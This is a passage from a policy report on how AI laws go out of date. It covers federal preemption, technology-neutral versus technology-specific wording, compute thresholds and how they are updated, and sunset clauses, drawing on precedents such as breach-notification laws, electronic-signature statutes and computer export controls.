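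Congress is also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Republican senators blocking attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. State laws may push Congress to act. This is at least as plausible as the argument defenders of preemption can make, that state laws let Congress avoid the subject. The law professor Roderick Hills, whom Adkins and colleagues quote, argues that state regulation makes Congress a more honest and accountable regulator. Companies that face many state laws have a reason to lobby for a federal one, but much of that reason disappears if Congress bars the state laws first.

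### Breach notification: fifty states and no federal law

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. It took effect in July 2003 and covered names combined with details such as Social Security numbers or bank account credentials. Other states paid little attention until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold records to fraudsters. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as the law required, and then to about 110,000 people elsewhere after officials in other states protested. Most states had a similar law by the end of 2006, and Alabama became the fiftieth to pass one in 2018. Over those years Congress debated national bills but passed none that covered businesses in general, partly because consumer groups and state attorneys general would not accept a weak federal law that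 overrode stronger state ones.

State data-breach notification laws still differ. Florida gives companies 30 days to notify people, and Texas gives them 60. California requires a notice even if harm is unlikely, while many states do not. California also requires the notice to describe the nature of the breach, which Massachusetts forbids, so a company needs a separate letter for each state, but the second letter costs very little. It can usually handle the other differences by following the shortest deadline and the broadest definition.

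States also updated these laws without Congress. California extended its law to cover medical information and later online passwords, and other states made similar changes at different times. But people in Alabama waited 15 years longer than Californians for a legal right to notice.

Chatbot notices and AI incident reports resemble data breach notices, because a company can follow the strictest state's rules or prepare several versions. This precedent suggests that Congress could leave such rules to the states with a tolerable burden on companies. It offers little guidance on rules for training AI models.

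### The Internet Tax Freedom Act: three years that became permanent

In 1998 Congress feared that a patchwork of "unpredictable and overly burdensome" state taxes would slow the growth of the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, along with taxes that treated online sales worse than offline ones. The thirteen states that already taxed access could keep doing so.

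Congress extended the three-year bar eight times before making it permanent in February 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). The only real gap came when the bar expired in November 2003 and Congress did not renew it until 2004.

The early renewals helped keep the law current. Some states had begun to tax DSL, a form of broadband over telephone lines, by calling it a telecommunications service. In 2004 Congress redefined internet access to include DSL and took internet phone calls out of the ban. It also ordered its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study the ban's cost. In *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (2006), GAO found the total effect on state revenue unclear. According to The Tax Adviser (2015), Congress spent months debating whether to extend the ban, end it or make it permanent, and President George W.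 Bush signed a seven-year renewal the day before the ban was due to expire in 2007.

The five extensions in 2014 and 2015 mostly moved the expiration date. Congress attached at least four of them to spending bills, and another lasted only 11 days. The permanent ban on taxing internet access passed the Senate by 75 votes to 20 (The Tax Adviser, 2016). By then only six or seven states still taxed internet access, and they collected about $563 million a year. By one estimate, all states together were forgoing up to $6.5 billion a year, but most had never collected that money and had no budget that depended on it. Ending the ban could have put a new tax on every customer's bill.

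Courts still had to interpret the Internet Tax Freedom Act after Congress made it permanent. When Chicago extended its 9% amusement tax to streaming services, subscribers sued because the city taxed jukeboxes differently. An Illinois appeals court upheld the tax in 2019, reasoning that people use jukeboxes in public but stream at home. Courts would have similar trouble deciding which AI laws "specifically" regulate development.

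Federal preemption of state AI laws may also raise a constitutional problem. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. Legal scholars disagree about whether the ruling threatens the internet tax ban. A valid preemption law regulates private parties or gives them rights, so a moratorium on state AI laws would probably be legally safer if it came with federal duties for AI developers, unlike the one the House proposed in 2025.

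### What a three-year bar on AI laws would do

The tax precedent suggests that a three-year bar on AI laws could last longer than three years. But supporters may find the AI bar harder to renew, because a serious AI accident while it was in force would give opponents a strong case, whereas few voters notice the revenue that states lose to a tax ban. The AI draft would also suspend laws that states already enforce, while the tax ban let existing taxes continue, so California and New York would have more to regain than most states had in 2016.

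Under the June draft, only the bar on state laws about AI development would expire after three years, while developers' federal duties would continue. The federal rules would therefore start as a ceiling on those state laws and become a floor. This is better than a permanent ceiling, because the states could act again if Congress did nothing. The advantage would last only if any renewal had to pass as its own bill, with evidence about what the bar had done. The tax ban's renewals in 2014 and 2015 show how easily a renewal can pass inside a spending bill.

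Three years is also a long time for a rule about AI development. At the current rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, would double ten times in that period. A federal bar on state laws that began in March 2027 would end in March 2030, but the Texas legislature would not hold its next regular session until January 2031.

States that already had laws would not need to wait for a legislative session, because a preempted statute normally stays on the books and becomes enforceable again when preemption ends. But legislators have little reason to amend a law that nobody can enforce, so California's frontier AI law could return in 2030 with its 2025 wording and computing threshold.

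## Technology-specific and technology-neutral wording

When a law returns unamended after years of federal preemption, how current it is depends on its original wording. Technology-specific wording names a method or product, such as one kind of encryption. Technology-neutral wording describes a function or effect, such as signing a contract, and lets people choose the method. The EU wrote neutrality into its telecommunications law in 2002 so that regulators would not favour one kind of network over another, and later applied the principle to much of its digital law.

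Supporters of technology-neutral wording say legislatures will not have to amend it when technology changes, because courts can interpret the old words to cover new cases. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make this case for judge-made law in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, since such law was seldom written with any technology in mind. Defamation law, for example, has never required that a person compose the false statement, so they think courts can apply it to a chatbot's output without a new statute.

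Court interpretation is a slow and limited way to update a law. It requires a lawsuit and takes as long as the lawsuit does. A judge can decide that an old word covers a new thing, but usually cannot change a number or write a new duty. If nobody sues, companies have to guess what the law means.

### Two laws on electronic signatures

Electronic signatures allow a fairly direct comparison, because American drafters wrote both technology-specific and technology-neutral laws on them within five years. Utah's Digital Signature Act came first, in March 1995, and relied on public-key cryptography. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) explains the method. When Alice signs a contract to email to Bob, her software runs it through a formula to produce a short code that, in practice, no other document would produce. It then encrypts the code with a private key that only she holds. Bob's software runs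 the same formula on the contract he received and decrypts Alice's code with her public key, which anyone can look up. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the contract and the signer held Alice's private key. Bob still needs to know that the public key is hers, so a business called a certification authority checks her identity and issues a certificate linking her to the key.

Utah built a regulated industry around this method. Licensed certification authorities had to pass a yearly audit and post a financial guarantee. Under the first version of the act, only lawyers, financial institutions, title companies and certain public bodies could apply for a licence. Authorities could operate without a licence, and other kinds of signature could still be valid under general law, but only signatures backed by a licensed authority received the legal advantages in the act.

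Biddle wrote that more than ten states were developing laws similar to Utah's, and Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* reported enquiries from half a dozen governments and from large companies. Biddle thought the act was a poor model because it put potentially unlimited risk on people who used digital signatures. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* reports other early criticisms, including that a few companies owned the patents on the method and that writing it into law might discourage people from inventing alternatives. Later laws dropped Utah's reference to X.509, a particular format for certificates, but they were still not technology-neutral because they kept the system built around it.

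Utah's digital signature act never attracted customers. Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, blamed online shops, which did not want to slow down sales by making people register for a digital identity. Credit cards worked well enough, since customers could lose at most $50 to fraud and the industry wrote off the rest. Windley, a former chief information officer of Utah, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) that nobody was using the act. The state repealed it in March 2006. The repeal bill as introduced, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, struck out 29 sections and amended 12 others, including provisions on company filings and controlled substances, partly because references to digital signatures had spread through the state's code.

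Washington State kept a similar act for 21 years. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report HB 1908* (2019), no licensed certification authorities remained by January 2019, and legislators repealed the act that year with no votes against.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) took the opposite approach. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for every state to adopt, wrote it to remove legal obstacles to doing business without paper. One obstacle was the requirement to keep cancelled cheques, which a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study had found in more than 2,500 state laws.

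| | Utah's act | Uniform act |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a signature | A code made with public-key cryptography | Any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person uses with the intent to sign |
| Evidence of who signed | A certificate from a certification authority | Whatever the circumstances show |
| The state's role | Licenses and supervises the authorities | Sets rules only for its own electronic records |
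| Purpose | To build a system for secure signatures | To give electronic records the same standing as paper |

Congress then gave states a reason to adopt the uniform text. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, became law on 30 June 2000 and made electronic signatures valid across the country. Under the U.S. Code, a state can replace E-SIGN's main rule with its own law either by enacting the uniform act in the form approved in 1999 or by writing its own rules, provided those rules are consistent with E-SIGN and give no specific technology a higher legal status. Utah's 1995 act would not meet the conditions for the second option because it gave a specific technology higher legal status.

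The Utah Legislature had passed the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) in the same year. The state had both acts for six years, and the new act's sponsor, Senator Lyle Hillyard, later proposed repealing the older one. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the older act's conflict with the two neutral laws and its lack of users.

By 2020 the uniform act was law in 47 states. Washington followed that year, and Illinois became the 49th in June 2021, leaving New York as the exception, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021). National Notary Association's *WA Senate Bill 6028* says the act spread because states wanted their own law to govern rather than the federal law, E-SIGN. E-SIGN probably sped up adoption, but it doesn't fully explain it, because California had already enacted the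 uniform act in 1999.

The success of the uniform act does not prove that neutral wording is better in general. Utah's chosen technology never went out of date, since web browsers still use public-key cryptography and X.509 certificates to check that a site is genuine. Utah's legislators guessed wrong about who would want certificates, which websites got and ordinary signers mostly did not. Neutral wording was also easier to use in the uniform act because the act lets people do something they already want to do and requires almost nothing of them. An AI law that requires an audit or a safety plan has to specify who must comply and what counts as enough, and a phrase like "any process" would not specify either.

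### Stretching the uniform act to new technology

Blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain, were an early test of the uniform act. Slaw's *Blockchain Legislation* (2019) reports that several states amended their versions to mention them. E-SIGN protects the 1999 text, so a state that alters its copy may lose that protection, and Svikhart (2017) argued that Arizona had endangered its law in this way. In January 2019 the Uniform Law Commission, as the conference now calls itself, advised that the text already covered blockchains and that blockchain-specific laws could undermine its neutrality. Washington repealed its blockchain provisions when it adopted the uniform act in 2020, according to Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6028* (2020). The federal rule that helped the wording spread therefore also discourages states from changing it, even if they later have a good reason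 to.

Technology-neutral wording is harder to apply to AI agents. The uniform act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to act or respond without anyone reviewing each step. The drafters' official comment treats such a program as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The comment assumes that the program follows preset instructions, but adds that AI might one day learn and act autonomously, and that courts could then read the definition to reflect this. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies the definition to today's AI shopping agents and concludes that purchases they make can be valid.

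Suppose the companion chatbot from earlier sections agrees to a rent increase on a user's behalf. The old definition covers the bot, so the user may have a new lease. Other parts of the act fit less well. One section lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's machine, if the machine gave no chance to correct it. The drafters were thinking of a customer who types 100 instead of 10. The section covers the person's own error and may not help if the person's AI made it. Forkast, a news site, reported similar doubts in 2026 about disclosure and consent, which rest on the assumption that a human is reading the terms.

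### The 180-day line for stored email

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 also named no products, but it set a 180-day threshold that depended on the technology of the time. The act governs when American investigators can obtain email from the company that stores it. For messages in storage for 180 days or less, they needed a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime. For older messages, they could use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance, or a court order with a lower standard of proof, as long as they notified the customer, though they could often delay the notice.

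The six-month rule made sense in 1986, when people dialled in and downloaded their mail, and the company usually deleted its copy. Disk space cost tens of dollars a megabyte, so few companies would keep messages for long. A message left on the server for six months looked abandoned, or at best like a business record that the customer had handed to someone else. In 2004 Google began to offer Gmail users a gigabyte of free storage, which would have cost tens of thousands of dollars at 1986 prices, and encouraged them never to delete anything. A rule meant for abandoned mail then covered most of a person's correspondence.

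Courts could not read the act's "180 days" to mean any other period, but they could interpret its other wording, and they sometimes disagreed. The act's protection depends on whether a message is in "electronic storage", which includes copies kept for backup. A federal appeals court in California decided in 2004 that an opened message left on the server could count as a backup, while South Carolina's Supreme Court decided in 2012 that the opened emails in its case did not.

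In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee ruled that the Fourth Amendment protects email much as it protects letters and phone calls. It held the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government demand the contents of emails without a warrant. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails from Steven Warshak's internet provider without one, but the court let the government use them because the investigators had relied on the act in good faith. The ruling bound only federal courts in those four states, though large email companies soon insisted on warrants throughout the country.

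Almost everyone then agreed that the line was obsolete. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat email differently after 180 days. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill to require warrants. In the Senate, the bill faced objections from the Securities and Exchange Commission and other civil regulators, because they cannot obtain warrants. Senators also proposed amendments, including one to widen the FBI's access to records of people's internet use, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. The House passed it again in 2017, but the Senate did not take it up.

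The law professor Paul Ohm has defended technology-specific surveillance laws because legislators have to reconsider them when the technology changes. The record gives his argument little support. Utah took eleven years to repeal an act that hardly anyone used, and Congress failed to correct one number in a law thirty years after writing it, despite a unanimous vote in one chamber. An outdated law may persuade legislators that they should act, but they still have to agree on whatever else is attached to the bill.

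### When the AI Act's categories stopped working

The European Commission presented its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act as technology-neutral and future-proof. Its definition of AI referred to a list of techniques, but the Commission could have updated the list without a new law. The duties depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had in mind. Software for choosing between job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not, whatever techniques they used.

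A general-purpose model does not have an intended purpose in this sense. The same model can suggest a diagnosis, write a poem and correct computer code, and its developer has no particular use in mind. If the developer's intentions decided the matter, the developer could claim that its model had no high-risk purpose and have almost no duties. If every possible use counted, the developer would have to meet the high-risk duties for uses it had never heard of. The proposal could also have made a small company that built a medical product on the model responsible for that product, including the quality of training data it could not inspect.

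National governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT came out, and their negotiators discussed general-purpose systems from late 2021. In December 2022 they agreed on a draft that extended the high-risk requirements to such systems and left the Commission to work out how they would apply. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers in June 2023. The final act followed that approach, with a new chapter that requires documentation for nearly all general-purpose models and safety work for those above a compute threshold.

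France, Germany, Italy and industry groups objected to the two tiers during the negotiations, arguing that the act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. They were right that the new chapter departs from technological neutrality, but without it the act would have done little to regulate the developers of the models behind most new products.

Legal scholars have drawn different lessons from this history. On one reading, it shows the limits of neutral drafting. No interpretation could have fitted models with no fixed purpose into a scheme based on purpose, so legislators had to replace the scheme's foundations. They could do so only because they had not yet adopted the act. Had it passed before November 2022, the EU would have had a new law with obsolete categories. On this view, drafters should stop looking for permanent wording and plan for orderly change.

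On another reading, the chapter on one specific kind of model made the act less neutral but more future-proof, because it closed a gap that the act's broad definition of AI had left open. The broad definition lets the act cover systems that nobody has built yet. On this view, the test of wording is whether it widens or narrows the law's reach as technology develops, so neutral and specific provisions can work together.

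The second reading describes the text better, because the original scheme is still there. The act bans some uses and lists others as high-risk, and a hiring tool falls into the same class as it did in 2021. The new chapter supplements those categories to cover models that did not fit them. The first reading is stronger on timing. The EU did amend the act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, so it could still be changed after adoption. But a new date is much easier to agree on than a new chapter, and the chapter took more than a year of argument even while the whole text was open to negotiation.

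### Missed details and failed categories

Both readings depend on the difference between a rule that misses a detail and a rule whose categories have failed. One test is whether editing a single entry would repair the rule. Congress could have fixed the 180-day line by deleting a number, because "email" and "warrant" still meant what they had meant in 1986. Adding "chatbots" to the high-risk list would not have repaired the EU's 2021 draft, because a chatbot would have faced the same duties whether it was writing a poem or giving a diagnosis, and the next general-purpose product might not have been a chatbot.

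Neutral wording helps when drafters missed a detail about what a word covers, as with blockchains under the uniform act. It does not help when the missed detail is a number, and it can hide a failing category because the words still seem to apply. Dickinson and Frazier cite the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Its drafters expected new media, but courts now struggle to apply the act to works that people make with AI. The clause about media does not specify how much of the work a human author has to do.

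If a companion-chatbot law requires a warning that does not reach people the bot writes to, such as landlords, legislators can extend the duty. They would have a harder time if people stopped using separate companion products and confided in the same general assistant that handles their email and shopping. A statute limited to products sold for companionship would then miss most of the conversations it was meant to cover. California's law partly avoids this problem by defining a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs, although it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Under this wider definition, a company that never set out to sell companionship may have to ask a court whether its assistant is a companion chatbot.

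## Numerical thresholds and how they are updated

Courts could not change the 180-day threshold for stored email, and they cannot change the compute thresholds in laws on frontier models. The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, while the laws of California, New York and Illinois start at $10^{26}$. Each has asked an official body to keep its law under review, but only the EU's body can change the threshold without a new law.

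### Why legislators count operations

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and models trained with more of them tend to score higher on tests of ability. Legislators therefore use the total number of operations as a proxy for a model's ability. The total also identifies rich developers, because large training runs are expensive. If a chip completes $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million.

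A developer can work out the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. This matters under California's act, which directs the California Department of Technology, as adviser on the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

Training compute is hard for outsiders to measure. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, but it rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed that level. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores. When tested on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude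 Opus 4 took between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so outsiders could not tell whether it exceeded the American threshold of $10^{26}$.

### How a fixed number drifts

As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, ordinary models exceed compute thresholds that legislators set for exceptional ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would do so by projecting the industry's total training compute and dividing it between large and small models according to past patterns. They expected the number of models newly exceeding the thresholds to rise each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast for notable models only. The table compares both forecasts with counts of existing models, including those that CSIS published in 2026.

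| Source | Date | Above $10^{25}$ | Above $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| CSIS, count | Mid-2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2030 | not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

A running total cannot fall from 33 to 18, so the two counts must follow different rules about which models and estimates to include. There are also fewer models above $10^{26}$ than forecast. Epoch AI expected about ten by the start of 2026, and CSIS found three in May 2026. Training runs may have grown more slowly than expected, but counts also miss models whose developers disclose nothing, so the shortfall is weak evidence against the forecasts.

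A rise in the number of models above the thresholds matters more in the EU than in the American states, because the EU's strictest duties apply to every model above its threshold. The states reserve their heaviest duties for the richest developers, so fifty more models from the same five companies would add few new safety frameworks.

A fixed threshold can also become too high over time. Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a model can match one that the law covers and still fall below the threshold. Distillation has the same effect. The states count any later training that a developer adds to an existing model, but a distilled model is a new one, and the computation used to train the larger model does not seem to count towards its total.

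### A threshold tied to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run so far. It covers any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computation. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady number that a regulator could plan for.

An example shows what each kind of threshold catches. The largest run on Epoch AI's 2025 list was xAI's Grok-3, released that February, at an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Epoch AI's median forecast has the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, which gives $9.7 \times 10^{27}$ by early 2027 and a moving threshold of $9.7 \times 10^{26}$. If we also assume, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model trained in early 2027 would match one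 that took nine times as much computation in early 2025.

| Model trained in early 2027 | Operations | Early-2025 equivalent | EU, $10^{25}$ | States, $10^{26}$ | A tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the world | $9.7 \times 10^{27}$ | $8.7 \times 10^{28}$ | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| From a mid-sized laboratory | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{27}$ | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
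| Small and efficient | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Smaller still | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The small, efficient model is as able as one that the states would have covered in 2025, but it now falls below their threshold. To keep covering the same abilities, the states would have to lower the threshold ninefold, to about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, while to keep covering only the largest runs they would have to raise it almost tenfold. After two years, the two corrected thresholds are nearly 90-fold apart. No single threshold can meet both aims, so legislators have to decide whether to regulate a level of danger or the leading developers.

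The moving threshold regulates only the leading developers, so it would no longer cover the mid-sized laboratory's model, although by this arithmetic that model is about ten times as far along as Grok-3 was. A model does not become safer because a competitor has trained a bigger one. This gap would matter less if the main worry were unknown new abilities, which should appear first in the largest models.

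A developer would also need to know the size of the largest run in the world, which its competitors may keep secret. An agency could avoid this problem by estimating the largest run once a year and publishing a fixed number for the next twelve months. South Korea already combines the two approaches by also requiring that a model be state of the art.

### Who can change the number

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
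|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a change? | The European Commission finds that the number no longer reflects the state of the art | Yearly advice from a state agency, from January 2027 | Yearly report from a state office, from January 2028 | Yearly report from a state agency, from January 2029 |
| How long does it take? | Months, once the Commission has a draft | As long as a bill takes | Same | Same |
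| What can change? | The number and the tests that supplement it | The definitions of a frontier model, frontier developer and large developer | Anything in the act | Anything in the act |
| What if nobody acts? | $10^{25}$ stays, but the Commission can still designate single models | $10^{26}$ stays | Same | Same |

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. This is a quick test, and the Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In the example above, it could raise the threshold so that ordinary models fall below it and still designate the smallest one. Designating models one by one would become hard if there were many efficient ones.

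The Commission changes the number by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or national governments object. Article 51 requires the Commission to update it when necessary but sets no date. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change, but the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second is mostly a reason to raise it.

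The power to update the threshold helps only if the Commission uses it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold dates from 2023, and in August 2026 the Commission could begin enforcing the rules that depend on it.

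California's legislators twice considered faster ways to update the threshold than the one they chose. The vetoed SB 1047 would have had an agency update the definition of a covered model by yearly regulation, according to the California Legislature. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but, according to a California Assembly analysis, amendments replaced this power with yearly advice to the legislature. Legislators must therefore adopt any update themselves, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. This gives companies some security, because no official can suddenly lower the threshold, but it also means the threshold can change only as quickly as the legislature can pass a bill.

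The first advice is due on 1 January 2027. If legislators acted on it immediately, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Governor Newsom signed the act. At Epoch AI's median growth rate, the largest training run would have grown about 30-fold in those 27 months. The agency must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as the act's purposes allow, so a federal law could determine California's threshold before the state updates it.

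The New York State Senate (2026) bill lets the state's new office make rules that add reporting requirements and implement the act, but it keeps the threshold in the statute. The office could therefore require more of the developers already covered but probably could not extend the act to new ones. In Illinois, the text from the Illinois General Assembly provides for "recommended updates to this Act, if any", in a yearly report that starts a year after the first audits. The report need not recommend any changes, and legislators have no duty to respond if it does.

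### The limit on exporting fast computers

The United States had a similar rule in the 1990s, when it required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. The computers could help design nuclear weapons or run military operations. Officials measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising them nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

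The limits had to rise because ordinary computers caught up with them. In 1997 Congress set a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS in law. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1997 threshold, an exporter would have had to notify the government before sending one to Israel.

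Congress let the president change the level, but the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* required a report to Congress on whether other countries already sold computers at the new speed, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. If Congress did nothing, the new level took effect after a waiting period, which was 180 days at first and 60 days after an amendment in October 2000.

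As a result, the limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, an almost sevenfold increase in 17 months. The waiting period did not always delay the president's changes. The August 2000 licensing limit applied immediately, according to GAO, apparently because the waiting period covered only the separate level at which exporters had to notify the government.

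The reports to Congress were much weaker. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government had relaxed the limits in 1996 on the basis of a university study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the January 2001 increase was also poorly justified. The increase a year later began with a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report predicted that ten companies would sell computers at the new speed by early 2002, but only one was doing so when the auditors contacted them in May. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign suppliers because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. The president's report also contained little on military uses and did not properly assess the effect on national security.

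Congress could have blocked any of these increases by passing a law, but an inadequate report did not stop one from taking effect. Opponents could object during the waiting period, but the president did not have to answer them. In 2002 the auditors suggested that Congress require full compliance before any further change. After another change, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the report incomplete.

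The measure itself, MTOPS, also went out of date, because buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster and get much of the power of one controlled machine. The State Department concluded that the government could no longer control fast computers effectively, while a Defense Department analysis found that clusters were not comparable to the controlled machines. By 2002, GAO was calling MTOPS a flawed measure. In 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the controls. The president replaced MTOPS with a new formula, weighted teraflops, in February 2006. That change took at least four years, whereas raising the threshold had taken months.

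AI thresholds could fail in a similar way. Some models now do much of their computing when they answer a question, and training compute leaves this out. For this reason, Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. If more of a model's ability came from this later computing, raising or lowering the threshold would not fix it. The European Commission can add other indicators by delegated act, which gives it more flexibility than an American agency has, but the presumption would still be based on the number of training operations.

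The export limit only needed to rise, and exporters had good reason to ask for that. AI developers have the same reason to ask for a higher threshold, but no company gains by asking for a lower one. The EU's scientific panel is the closest thing to a body responsible for seeking a lower threshold, since it can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the current one.

### Testing ability, or counting money

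Testing directly what a model can do, such as whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon, would avoid the problem of efficient models. But the results arrive after training, when a developer may already be using the model internally, and they depend on how hard the testers try. The state laws first select developers by computation and revenue, then require large ones to set their own capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Companies therefore set the most important thresholds themselves, but these can at least change without a new bill.

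New York's original 2025 act set a threshold for spending as well as operations. According to the New York State Senate, developers would have used average American cloud prices at the start of training to calculate whether a model passed $100 million. The $139 million run described earlier would have passed both tests. If chips later did twice the work for the same price, an identical run would cost about $69 million and fall outside the act. A dollar threshold therefore adjusts automatically for cheaper hardware, but not for better algorithms. It also still goes out of date, because investment in the largest run has roughly tripled each year.

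Revenue is easier to check than either, since companies already keep audited accounts. The California Assembly added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53 in July 2025 to spare small start-ups, and the final act raised it to $500 million. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer knows each January whether it counts as large. It also includes affiliates' revenue, so a big company cannot avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

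Some proposals regulate the company instead of the model. If a company passed a set size or spent enough on AI research, its duties would cover all its AI work, including small distilled models and systems that it never releases. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would set duties by developer size. The state laws do this only in part. They classify a company as "large" by revenue, but only if it has also trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations, and its framework has to cover only models above that line. A developer could therefore publish a careful plan for its flagship model and have no plan for a distilled copy that performs almost as well.

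A rule based on the company suits concerns about what developers do inside their own laboratories, because it does not depend on the size of any one training run. Like a computation threshold, it would miss a small group that builds something dangerous cheaply. A revenue test has a more avoidable gap, because investors can give a start-up billions of dollars before it sells anything. Such a start-up could train one of the world's largest models. Under the laws of New York and Illinois, it would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, and the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

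## Sunset clauses

A law with a sunset clause ends unless legislators renew it, whereas a compute threshold stays in force even if nobody updates it. The clause means that supporters must assemble a majority to keep the law, rather than opponents having to assemble one to repeal it.

### How an expiry date changes the votes

A sunset clause makes a difference because many people can block a bill. If a simple majority decided everything, a law that 55 of 100 legislators support would survive with or without one. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that Elbridge Gerry argued in the First Congress that a tax law without an end date would let the president or a single house stop its repeal.

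Suppose a legislature has one chamber of 100 members and needs 67 votes to override the governor's veto. The table shows how many members must support a law for it to survive.

| | Governor supports the law | Governor opposes the law |
|---|---|---|
| No sunset | 34 | 50 |
| Sunset | 51 | 67 |

A sunset clause can end a law that has the governor's backing but only minority support in the legislature, even when opponents lack the votes to repeal it over a veto. In most legislatures a second chamber, a committee chair or a leader who controls the agenda can also stop a bill, which makes permanent laws harder to repeal and temporary ones harder to renew. Gersen concludes that the two kinds of law differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this difference matters a great deal because passing any bill takes so much time and bargaining.

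When a law's sunset date arrives, legislators may study how the law has worked and renew it with suitable changes. They may instead renew it automatically by moving the date. If they cannot agree, the law lapses, even if most of them want to keep some version of it. Someone may also refuse to renew it unless they get something unrelated in return. Only renewal based on a study of how the law has worked is likely to bring it up to date.

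### The case for temporary laws, and their costs

Gersen argues that expiry dates suit fields in which legislators know little at first, such as newly recognised risks. A temporary law lets them act early and sets a time to decide again with better evidence. It also makes experiments easier, because a failed rule can expire without a vote. His main example is American terrorism law after September 2001, but the argument also applies to AI.

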